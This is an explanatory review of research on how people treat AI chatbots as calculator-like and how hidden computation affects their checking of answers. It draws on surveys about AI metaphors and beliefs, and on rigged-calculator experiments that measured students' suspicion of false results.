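# How people think of AI as a calculator, and how hidden computation affects the way they check its answers

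## What a calculator, a language model and a mental model are

A pocket calculator and an AI chatbot both take a question and return an answer, usually without showing the work in between. Suppose a diner wants to add a 20 per cent tip to a £10 meal. The diner keys 10 + 20 % into a calculator, which displays 12, then types the same problem into a chatbot, which replies that the total is £12. The answers match, but they came from quite different processes that neither screen shows. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a kind of calculator may accept its answer without checking it, out of a habit formed with calculators.

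### How a calculator works

When a person presses a calculator's keys, a circuit applies a fixed procedure to the numbers and operations in the order they arrive, and a display shows the result. For ordinary arithmetic, the procedure matches the rules that children learn at school. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby wrote those rules out formally in *Calculators are needlessly bad* (2000). The value of a written number is ten times the value of everything before the last digit, plus the last digit, so "12" means 10 × 1 + 2. The value of a sum is the value of its left side plus the value of its right side. Any expression can be broken down this way into smaller ones until only digits remain. So a person who knows arithmetic can work out what the display should show without knowing anything about the electronics.

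The percent key can give different results on different calculators. Thimbleby compared the results of keying 10 + 20 % on three Casio models. The SL300LC gave 12, which is 10 plus 20 per cent of 10, as a diner adding 20 per cent to a bill would expect. The fx-83W, which a primary school had recommended for Thimbleby's eleven-year-old daughter, gave 150. Its manual defines *a* + *b* % as 100 × (*a* + *b*) / *b*, which expresses the sum as a percentage of the second number. Here the sum is 30, which is 150 per cent of 20. The MC100 gave 10.204081, which is 10 divided by 0.98 and fits neither rule.

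All three calculators worked as their makers designed them to, and each would give the same result again if someone pressed the same keys from the same starting state. But even a calculator hides steps that sometimes matter. The fx-83W never shows the percent sign on its display, so a person looking at the finished calculation sees 10+20 above 150 and cannot tell which key caused the result.

### How a language model answers

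A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer piece by piece. Lin (2026) describes the process in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The software first splits the question into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each token that could come next. A selection rule then picks one. Some rules always pick the most likely token, while others pick at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete.

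As a made-up example, a model given the words "With the tip, the total is £" might assign a probability of 0.97 to "12", 0.01 to "10", and 0.02 to everything else combined. A random draw from these probabilities will nearly always produce "12" but occasionally something else, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities come from training. A long first phase adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives high probability to whichever token came next in a huge collection of text. Further training on sample answers and human preferences then adjusts the same weights to favour replies that people rate as helpful. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The loop has no built-in rule for addition like the one behind a calculator's plus key, so any adding the model does happens as it computes the probabilities.

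Companies build chatbots by combining a language model with stored instructions that precede the user's question, search, notes from earlier conversations, and tools that can run program code. The chatbot's software treats some of the model's output as a command, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's input text. This can change performance greatly. On GeneTuring, a set of test questions about genomics, Lin reports a score of 0.83 for a system that let a language model query outside databases, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools.

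The chatbot could have produced the diner's "£12" in at least two ways. The model may have generated it directly from the probabilities, or it may have written code that a computer then ran with the same kind of fixed arithmetic that a calculator uses. The two replies look the same unless the product shows the tool it used. Liao and Vaughan (2023) add in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that a change to any one component can alter how the whole application behaves, so a user who understands only the model does not yet understand the product.

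### Mental models

People rarely have any of this in mind when they type a question. They use a mental model, a working idea of what a system does and how, to predict its behaviour. Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, stress that a person can "run" such a model, mentally trying out an action before choosing it. The diner does this in a small way by expecting a total a little above £10. On the fx-83W, only that expectation would make 150 look odd.

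People often borrow their mental model from a machine they already know. Carroll and Olson call this a metaphor model, and their stock example is a person new to word processing who treats the program as a typewriter. These learners had little trouble with the letter keys, which work the same way on both machines, but kept making mistakes with backspace and carriage return, which work differently. Thinking of AI as a calculator is also a metaphor model, so we would expect it to lead to errors where AI differs from a calculator.

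*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, which cover what a system is for and how to use it, from structural ones, which cover how the system produces its results. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI writing assistants and treats structural knowledge as an addition to functional knowledge.

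People can use a program for days without forming a much more accurate mental model of it, as an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues found. They gave 62 people, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, an internet radio program that chose songs and accepted corrections. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar. Six multiple-choice questions then tested whether people could tell which action would produce a given result. Correct answers added points and wrong answers subtracted them, in proportion to the person's confidence, so scores could range from −24 to +24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on the first day and again on the fifth, after both groups had used the program at home. Neither group's average score changed significantly between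 the two tests.

People may use a calculator for years without learning how it works. *Psychology of calculator languages* (Mayer and Bayman, 1981) studied what people believed about the inside of a simple four-function calculator. Carroll and Olson report that the students in the study all had experience with calculators but disagreed about when the device does its arithmetic. Some thought it happened as soon as they pressed a number key, some after an operation key such as plus, and some only at the equals key. The disagreement makes no difference for a sum like 2 + 3, since the answer is 5 in every case. Carroll and Olson also mention a student in another study who decided that the plus and equals keys had no function because pressing them didn't visibly change the display.

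Researchers do not use the term "mental model" consistently, which makes their results harder to compare. Carroll and Olson reserve it for knowledge of how a system works, while Kulesza and colleagues also include knowledge of how to use it. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods studies use to try to capture a mental model: interviews, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. A person could easily do well on one of these and badly on another. The paper also gives an example of the harm a wrong model can cause. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should skip. A programmer who wrongly assumes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company.

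### Why the steps stay hidden

Intermediate steps are what a system computes between receiving a question and giving an answer, and opacity is the degree to which a user cannot see or follow them. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity, using spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection as examples. A company or state may withhold the steps on purpose. The steps may be available, but the user may lack the technical training to read them. Machine learning itself can also cause opacity, because programs derive their rules from data and the computation grows too large for anyone to follow.

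A calculator is opaque mainly because its users lack training, and partly because its maker withholds information. An engineer with the circuit diagram could trace every step of 10 + 20 %. Thimbleby, who had a degree in physics and two in computing, had to work out some of the percent key's rules by experiment because the manual left them out.

All of Burrell's causes can apply to a language model at once. Liao and Vaughan noted in 2023 that companies offered most of the powerful models only through an interface, or not at all, and often kept the size of the model and the make-up of its training data secret. Even full access would not have fully explained an output, because no technique could give a complete picture of the reasoning behind it, and experts did not yet fully understand the mechanism. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) summarises a list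 in which the computer scientist Ed Felten similarly distinguished confidential algorithms from complex ones. Felten's complex algorithms are ones that specialists understand well and lay people cannot, whereas Burrell's division also allows for computations that specialists cannot understand.

The remedy for hidden computation depends on why it is hidden. Publishing the steps helps when they are secret, and teaching helps when the user can't read them. Neither helps much when the computation is too large to follow. In that case, the user can get at most a shorter account of what happened, which may be wrong.

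### Relying on an answer

The best evidence of how critical someone is of a machine is what they do with its answers. Reliance means acting on a system's answer, while trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The two often go together, but a diner in a hurry may pay the £12 while doubting the chatbot, and another may think highly of the chatbot and still do the sum in their head. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and notes that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A questionnaire about trust can therefore miss both whether people act on a system's answers and why.

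*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines good and bad outcomes by both the quality of the answer and the person's response to it.

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** (£12) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** (£150) | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They regard accepting everything a system produces as mere compliance, even when the results are good. If the system is right 95 times in 100, a person who accepts every answer ends up with 95 right answers, which may be better than they could manage alone, but they have not distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones.

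Studies also define overreliance differently. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. The table above also includes people who accept a wrong answer without first having one of their own. This difference affects how well the experiments apply to everyday use, because most people who ask a chatbot a question have not answered it first. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people typically give their own answer before they see the machine's.

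The two main questions are whether people become less critical when they cannot see the steps behind an answer, and whether showing them the steps helps. Studying calculators alone cannot answer the first, because a calculator hides its steps and is also highly reliable, and either fact could explain why people seldom check it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing some speed at mental arithmetic is acceptable when the tool is nearly always right, but that language models are not yet that reliable across the range of things people ask of them. To isolate the effect of seeing the steps, an experiment has to keep the answers the same and change only what people see. It also has to include both right and wrong answers, because seeing the steps might make people reject more of both, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance without making people better at telling right answers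 from wrong ones.

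## How people come to expect calculator-like behaviour from AI

Most adults learned to use a calculator at school and have rarely seen one make a mistake. By analogy, they may expect a chatbot to be just as reliable.

### How an analogy carries expectations across

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed a theory of how people reason from a familiar thing, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. Something about the target reminds a person of the base. They then match the parts of the two by the role each plays, regardless of what the parts look like, and assume that something they know about the base also holds for the target.

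Gentner's best-known example compares an atom with the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets, because in both systems small things revolve around a heavy thing that attracts them. The sun's heat and colour are not part of that arrangement, so people don't conclude that a nucleus is hot and yellow.

When a diner asks a chatbot to work out a tip, typing a sum and getting a number back is enough to remind them of a calculator. The typed question corresponds to the keys, the reply to the display, and the unseen computation to the circuit. The diner can then use what they know about calculators to fill the gaps in what they know about chatbots.

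When people reason by analogy, they carry over only some of what they know about one thing to another. Gentner proposed that they prefer facts that belong to a connected system, especially one of cause and effect, and later experiments supported this. When people used an analogy to make a prediction, they favoured facts that followed from a matching causal system over equally plausible facts that stood alone.

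People's beliefs about calculators are connected by the fact that a calculator applies a fixed procedure. Its answers are therefore exact, and the same keys give the same answer every time. The procedure leaves no room for opinions, and if an answer looks wrong, the most likely cause is that someone pressed the wrong key. A person who assumes that a chatbot also follows a fixed procedure has reason to expect exact, consistent answers that contain no opinions, and to blame the input when an answer looks wrong.

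A language model that samples tokens from a probability distribution can give different answers to the same question, even though people expect the same one every time. The belief that errors come from the input may do more harm in practice, because someone who holds it will reword the question after a strange answer when they should doubt the answer.

Structure-mapping explains how these expectations could spread, but not how often people start by comparing AI to a calculator. Some writers call a language model a "calculator for words", though others dispute the phrase. People might instead compare it to a search engine, a library or a well-informed friend, and would then carry over different expectations.

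### High expectations of machines, and what an error does to them

People can also expect accuracy from a machine without having a particular machine in mind. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people notice that a machine is doing a job and assume it will be accurate, secure and unbiased. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people make an airline reservation with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more likely to reveal their credit card details to the machine. Those who believed most strongly in the shortcut were more open with the machine than the others, while the two groups treated the human agent alike. The experiment bears only indirectly on how people check answers, because handing over a card number is a different decision from accepting an answer.

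In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which users gave an AI system's advice more weight than their own first estimate. In older studies of advice-taking, people often favoured their own judgement.

In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 university students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated or human aid. The students said they favoured the automated aid, but during the task they tended to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to neglect useful help from the machine than from the human. The researchers attributed this mismatch to what they called a perfect automation schema, in which people expect occasional mistakes from a human but expect a machine to be right nearly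 always, so the machine's mistakes stand out and count heavily against it.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues studied this fall in trust with the same kind of task in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who were told why trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

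Trust may collapse because of all-or-none thinking, the belief that an automated system either works or doesn't, rather than because of high expectations. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) measured the two separately and found that only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger drop in trust after errors. This belief fits a calculator quite well, since one that got 2 + 3 wrong would be broken, but it fits a chatbot badly because a chatbot can fail at one question and do well at the next.

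Evidence on whether trust in AI falls in the same way is mixed. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people overestimated what AI agents could do, unless they saw a weakness early on, in which case they then underestimated the agents. That fits the perfect automation schema.

Regular chatbot users seem more forgiving. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the US and India who used chatbots at least weekly. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, well over half recalled getting inaccurate information at least once, but few could describe a specific case, and the experience had not put them off. They corrected the chatbot and asked again, but were not as patient with news outlets. However, the interviews excluded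 anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad answer.

How people interpret an error also depends on what they think caused it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People who had a computer science background or used language models heavily treated such a reply as a machine error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and frightening. Experience with calculators lets people explain a wrong number as a mistyped key, but it gives them no explanation for a fluent paragraph of nonsense.

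### What people compare AI with

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and participants completed the phrase "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers removed answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software then grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20. The table gives the six largest groups and two smaller ones that grew.

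| AI is like a… | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No significant trend |
| Brain | 10% | No significant trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

"Tool" was narrowly the largest group. It includes calculators, engines, household appliances, hammers and Swiss Army knives. The researchers did not count calculators separately, so the share of people who thought of one is unknown, but it is probably well under 10 per cent. One person described AI as a very smart scientific calculator with internet access that "still needs input to have an accurate output". This is almost the same view that calculator users have of errors, that they come from the input.

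No single metaphor dominates. Search engines and libraries together account for about 14 per cent of the metaphors, and assistants, teachers and friends for about 13 per cent. Some answers fit both groups, such as one respondent's description of AI as what you would get "if google pretended to be a human".

People's metaphors for AI have become less calculator-like over time. The share comparing AI to a computer fell (its correlation with time was −0.92), as did the share comparing it to a search engine (−0.63), while the shares for teachers and friends rose (0.75 for both). A correlation close to 1 or −1 means the monthly share moved steadily in one direction, though not necessarily very far. Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and the warmth score by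 41 per cent, but the competence score fell by 8 per cent. We would expect the opposite if people had been coming to see AI as a precise instrument.

Of the 20 groups, "god", "brain" and "thief" predicted trust and willingness to use AI most strongly, with "thief" predicting less of both. Seeing AI as a tool was a weaker predictor of trust. These results come from a questionnaire, so they don't show who would have checked an AI's sums.

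The metaphor data end in August 2024, and more recent surveys have asked about other things. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people named robots or science fiction. Searching for information was among the main uses of chatbots in the same survey of 5,119 people. Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries above search results. People interviewed for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* described chatbots as a faster way to get information than searching or browsing. For someone who meets AI at the top of a page of search results, a search engine is a more obvious comparison than a calculator.

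### What people think happens inside

A metaphor gives only a rough idea of how someone thinks a system works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults more directly what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The survey had a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the survey data, reports that about 45 per cent chose looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 per cent chose the right answer, guessing which words should come next from learned patterns. Another 21 per cent chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought that a human in the background writes each reply.

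Someone who believes that an AI looks up its answers in a database has much the same reasons as a calculator user to expect an exact answer, and to expect the same one next time, even though a calculator has no stored answer to 10 + 20 % and has to work one out. Including the people who chose a script, two-thirds of the sample thought that the answer existed before anyone asked the question.

The survey did not include working out an answer by fixed rules as an option, so it can't show how many people would have chosen a description closer to a calculator. A separate question about how AI learns to write did have an answer about rules. A third of the sample thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, while 39 per cent correctly chose reading huge amounts of text. Older people were more likely to choose the rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

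There is also some basis for choosing the database answer. Many chatbots now search the web or query a database before they reply, so a person might choose that option after watching a product do this. The mistake is to assume that the reply is a copy of what the search found. According to the reanalysis, the database belief may lead people to trust a chatbot's answers too much. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people who held the belief checked answers less often.

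Using chatbots did not seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose word prediction and 44 per cent chose the database, almost the same as in the full sample. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means an AI making something up (49 per cent compared with 52 per cent).

A newer survey suggests that people's confidence in their understanding of AI grows with use more than their knowledge does. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent of the 5,154 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48 per cent on average, when guessing would give about 50. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but their average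 score was 49 per cent.

Surveys with fixed options can't show where these ideas come from. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to find out how ordinary users explain chatbots to themselves. Participants explained where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what it is like and what to expect from it. They built these explanations by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chatbot use, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The explanations then shaped how they used chatbots. Analogy is therefore only one source of these beliefs, and someone who has never thought of a calculator could still form a similar belief by interpreting the word "machine".

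Researchers call such informal explanations folk theories. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out that they can be incomplete and still useful, because a mental model only has to capture the behaviour that matters to the user. Picturing AI as a database works tolerably well when someone asks for the capital of France, but it doesn't prepare them for the possibility that the next answer is made up.

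### A calculator, a search engine or a person

To tell which picture someone is using, it helps to look at situations where the pictures lead to different expectations.

| | Calculator | Search engine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking the same question again** | Gives the same answer | Gives the same answer until the sources change | May give a different answer |
| **Opinions** | None | None of its own, but advertisers may influence the results | Likely |
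| **A wrong answer suggests** | A mistyped key | A badly worded search or a poor source | A mistake, ignorance or dishonesty |

Seymour and colleagues' own study gives some evidence on each row. They watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in the Edge browser. The participants thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend city visit, then answered questions. All came from King's College London, 17 were women, and the average age was 25. They had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but not Copilot. The researchers looked for themes and mostly did not count how many people held each belief.

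Seymour and colleagues found a common belief that Copilot would give the same response to the same question at a later date, as long as its sources had not changed. That condition fits a search engine rather than a calculator, which has no sources. Participants also thought that a small change in wording could change the answer, which is closer to how a language model behaves.

When Copilot didn't return what participants wanted, they often blamed themselves and felt that a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked. This is the best evidence in the study that they expected Copilot to behave like a calculator, since a calculator user would also blame themselves for mistyping a key. But people also learn to reword failed web searches, so the participants' reaction could also reflect an expectation that Copilot would behave like a search engine.

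People disagreed more about whether chatbots have opinions or biases. One person in the CNTI interviews argued that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information, and another called them "nothing but a library". But several of Seymour and colleagues' participants wondered whether companies had paid to appear in the answers, as they do in search results, and many assumed that Microsoft had programmed Copilot to favour its own websites. One participant called Copilot "he" when discussing how it reported current events, and suspected it of sneaking in an article that reflected its own opinion.

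Where the calculator and the search engine lead to different expectations, participants mostly leaned towards the search engine, which Seymour and colleagues name as the most common way of thinking about Copilot. The product encouraged this comparison. It displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while participants waited for a reply, and it does run a web search and use the results to write its answer. Participants might have compared a chatbot that showed no such messages to a different machine.

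People also saw AI as human-like, and often they were the same people who saw it as a calculator. Some participants phrased their prompts as they would speak to a person, and one described using Copilot as a conversation with someone in front of them. CNTI's interviewees talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" and "think". For some this was only shorthand, but it led others to assume that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. The habit is much older than language models. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recounts how ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple rules, impressed people as a kind of therapist. In the paper's interviews with AI professionals, and in the millions of newspaper articles and social media posts it covered, views of AI ranged from a conventional software tool to a human-like coworker or companion. *Presenting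 Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that such views can also shift with how someone introduces the system.

People do not trust chatbots as much as calculators, or even quite as much as search engines. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63 and 70 per cent at least somewhat trusted chatbot information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. On most topics, though, respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more.

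Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine ought to make people more critical than thinking of it as a calculator, because search engine users already know they can check an answer by opening its source. Seymour and colleagues' participants said they would check anything with real consequences, usually by searching the web, where Copilot had got its material. But they rarely opened the sources that Copilot cited. The citations alone reassured them, especially when the answer sounded plausible. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, trusted a cited page because its address suggested to them that it came from the health service. The page actually offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and the training's name included the word "thyme". After the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant still thought the answer was correct because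 it sounded logical, but began to wonder whether it was true.

CNTI also found that most of its interviewees took the presence of sources as proof of accuracy. One said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

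## How well people catch a calculator's wrong answers

People can often check a calculator's answer with a rough estimate, whereas checking a chatbot's sources requires opening pages and reading them. The Open University's *The test of reasonableness*, part of a bookkeeping course, describes someone who adds 36 and 44 on a calculator and gets 110. Both numbers are below 50, so the total must be below 100, and the person has probably pressed a wrong key. Calculators are therefore good for studying how often people check a machine's answer when checking is easy.

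### A calculator programmed to be wrong

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that showed false answers to certain problems. The false answers simulated those people get when they mistype a number or choose the wrong operation. The 482 students in the three studies took part for course credit and thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

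In Study 1, 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette answered six arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator. They also answered 28 questions that measured their numeracy, or how well they understood and used numbers. They could take as long as they liked. Half the students had a calculator that worked properly. The other half had one that added 15 per cent to the answers to the third and fifth problems and rounded the results to whole numbers. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12.

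The researchers looked for two signs of suspicion on each problem. One was overriding the calculator, which meant typing in the whole problem, seeing the false answer and then submitting the correct one. The other was typing the problem in at least twice. The calculator repeated the same false answer each time, so some students who counted as suspicious may still have submitted it. At the end, students could give feedback in a box on the screen, and the researchers noted who mentioned doubts about the calculator.

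Few students showed any suspicion. Of the 94 who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21 per cent) did, as did 8 (7 per cent) of the 109 who used it for the division. Only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned doubts in the general feedback box at the end. More may have had doubts, since they were not asked about the calculator specifically.

The problems were not too hard. Among students with the working calculator, 97.5 per cent got the subtraction problem right and 87 per cent got the division problem right. Almost none of these students typed either problem twice, so retyping probably meant that something had looked wrong to the student.

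### Larger errors and a prize

LaCour and colleagues thought the errors in Study 1 might have been too subtle, so they tried errors of 30, 60, 90 and 120 per cent on 61 people. Only the 120 per cent errors raised much suspicion. In Study 2, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, the calculator therefore added 120 per cent, showing 114 for the subtraction and about 1,240 for the division. On two new problems, it gave answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. It showed −63 for −9 × −7, reversing the sign, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, adding 3 to the correct answer.

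Study 3 repeated Study 2 with another 122 Texas Tech students, but this time the researchers promised $5 gift cards to 12 students drawn at random from the top 15 per cent of performers. The table gives the number of calculator users who showed suspicion on each problem.

| Problem | Right answer | Study 1 (15% error) | Study 2 (120% error) | Study 3 (120% error, prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
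| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | Not included | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | Not included | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

Some percentages LaCour and colleagues printed for Study 3 do not match these counts. They gave 38.30 per cent for the division, but 28 of 94 is 29.79 per cent. The printed figure is the correct percentage for 0.5 × 0.9, so they may have copied it from there, or the count could be wrong. For the subtraction they gave 52.21 per cent, but 53 of 96 is 55.21 per cent.

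Many more students caught the larger errors, but most still missed the division error. In Study 2, nearly three-quarters of those who used the calculator for 0.5 × 0.9 showed no suspicion when it gave 3.45. The share of students who mentioned doubts at the end rose to 47 of 120 in Study 2 and 54 of 122 in Study 3.

The prize seems to have made students try harder. They averaged 16.6 out of 28 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 for students in the first two studies. But they were not significantly more suspicious than the students in Study 2. Suspicion was higher on two of the problems and lower on the other two. The researchers did not randomly assign students to work with or without a prize. A $5 gift card is also a small reward, so people with more at stake might check more carefully.

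### Estimates that expose the false answers

A student could have caught each false answer with a few seconds of mental arithmetic. *Do you trust your calculator too much?*, from CSIRO's Double Helix, suggests looking at the last digits of 1994 and 1942. Since 4 − 2 is 2, the answer has to end in 2, which rules out both 60 and 114. The answer 114 is also too large, because two years in the same century can't be more than 99 years apart.

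Replacing 6,766 with a nearby number that 12 divides easily helps with the division. Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, calls this the compatible numbers strategy. The nearest convenient number is 7,200, and 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600. The right answer must be lower than 600, so 648 is too high and 1,240 is far too high.

Someone who estimates more crudely, rounding 6,766 to 7,000 and 12 to 10, gets 700, which makes the smaller error, 648, look plausible. This may be one reason so few students caught the division error in Study 1, but it doesn't explain why most students missed 1,240 in Study 2.

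Checking the answers to the other two problems depends more on knowing a rule than on estimating. The product of two negative numbers is always positive, so −63 has the wrong sign. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.5 halves it, so the answer must be less than 0.9, and 3.45 is impossible.

According to earlier research that LaCour and colleagues cite, students rarely make such estimates before they calculate, and many find them difficult. Craghead reports that in US national tests only 24 per cent of thirteen-year-olds correctly estimated 12/13 + 7/8, which is close to 2 because both fractions are close to 1. These results date from the early 1980s or before.

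### What made students more suspicious

Students with higher numeracy were more likely to show suspicion in all three studies. Each extra point on the 28 numeracy questions was associated with about 22 per cent higher odds of suspicion in Study 1 and 13 per cent in Study 2. Numeracy did not predict who used the calculator. Only three students across the three studies avoided it on all six original problems, so even those who could easily have done 1994 − 1942 in their heads tended to type it in.

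Students were also more likely to suspect a wrong answer when the problem described a real situation, at least when the error was large. Half the students saw the subtraction and division as bare calculations. The other half had to work out their grandmother's age in 1994 given that she was born in 1942, or the price of one credit hour given that a student had paid $6,766 for 12. In Study 1 the wording made no significant difference. In Study 2 the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high with the real situations. In Study 3 the odds were also higher, but the estimate of around a hundred times is too large to take literally.

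When LaCour and colleagues combined the three studies, they found that the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion among students who saw sums without a story. It seems to have mattered mainly because it made the stories absurd. Even someone who can't subtract can doubt that a woman born in 1942 was 114 years old in 1994. A price of $1,240 per credit hour is easier to believe, which may partly explain why fewer students caught the division error, though the researchers attributed this to the division being harder.

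Setting a problem in a real situation helps people catch wrong answers only if they think about the situation. *Does this Answer Make Sense?* (Deslis and Desli, 2022) describes a study by Menon in which 56 per cent of students aged 13 to 17 answered that nine passengers would need 2¼ vehicles.

In Study 1, LaCour and colleagues made half the students wait four seconds for each answer, thinking the delay might prompt them to work it out themselves. These students were not significantly more suspicious than the others, and they used the calculator about as often. But so few students in Study 1 showed suspicion that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They dropped the delay from the later studies.

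Students who were suspicious of the subtraction still used the calculator about as much as everyone else for the remaining problems. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments, by contrast, students who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. Perhaps the students with the calculator thought they had mistyped something, but the researchers did not ask them.

### Judging an answer when someone asks

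People do much better when someone asks them directly whether an answer could be right. Deslis and Desli gave 80 adults and 80 ten- and eleven-year-olds in Greece eight worked multiplications and divisions, four of them wrong, and asked them to decide whether each result could be correct and explain why. All the wrong results were clearly unreasonable, such as 7 × 9,092 = 6,364, which is smaller than 9,092. On average, the adults correctly judged 3.90 of the four wrong results and the children 3.51.

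The wrong answer of 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9 is just as unreasonable, yet only about a quarter of the calculator users in Study 2 showed suspicion of it. The comparison is rough, because the people and problems differed and the Greek participants did not see the results on a calculator. Still, it suggests that many of the American students could have recognised the wrong answers but didn't consider whether they were right. A reminder to check could also lead people to doubt some right answers, since the Greek adults did less well on the correct results, judging only 3.11 out of four correctly on average.

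Hidden steps can't be the only reason people use calculators uncritically. The students in LaCour and colleagues' studies could have redone every problem on paper, with no time limit, yet most accepted at least some of the false answers. Hidden steps could still be one of the reasons, but these studies couldn't test that, because every version of the calculator hid its working.

### When an estimate and a calculator disagree

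When someone's estimate conflicts with a calculator's answer, they still have to decide which one is wrong. Craghead describes an experiment in which Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt (1980) wired a calculator to give incorrect answers, then told students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed they had made a mistake in the estimate.

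LaCour and colleagues cite two later works that also used a rigged calculator to study how much highly numerate people defer to it. They are Reys's *Developing Computational Estimation Materials for the Middle Grades* (1984), which reports on a project that developed estimation lessons for American schools, and Glasgow and Reys's *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998).

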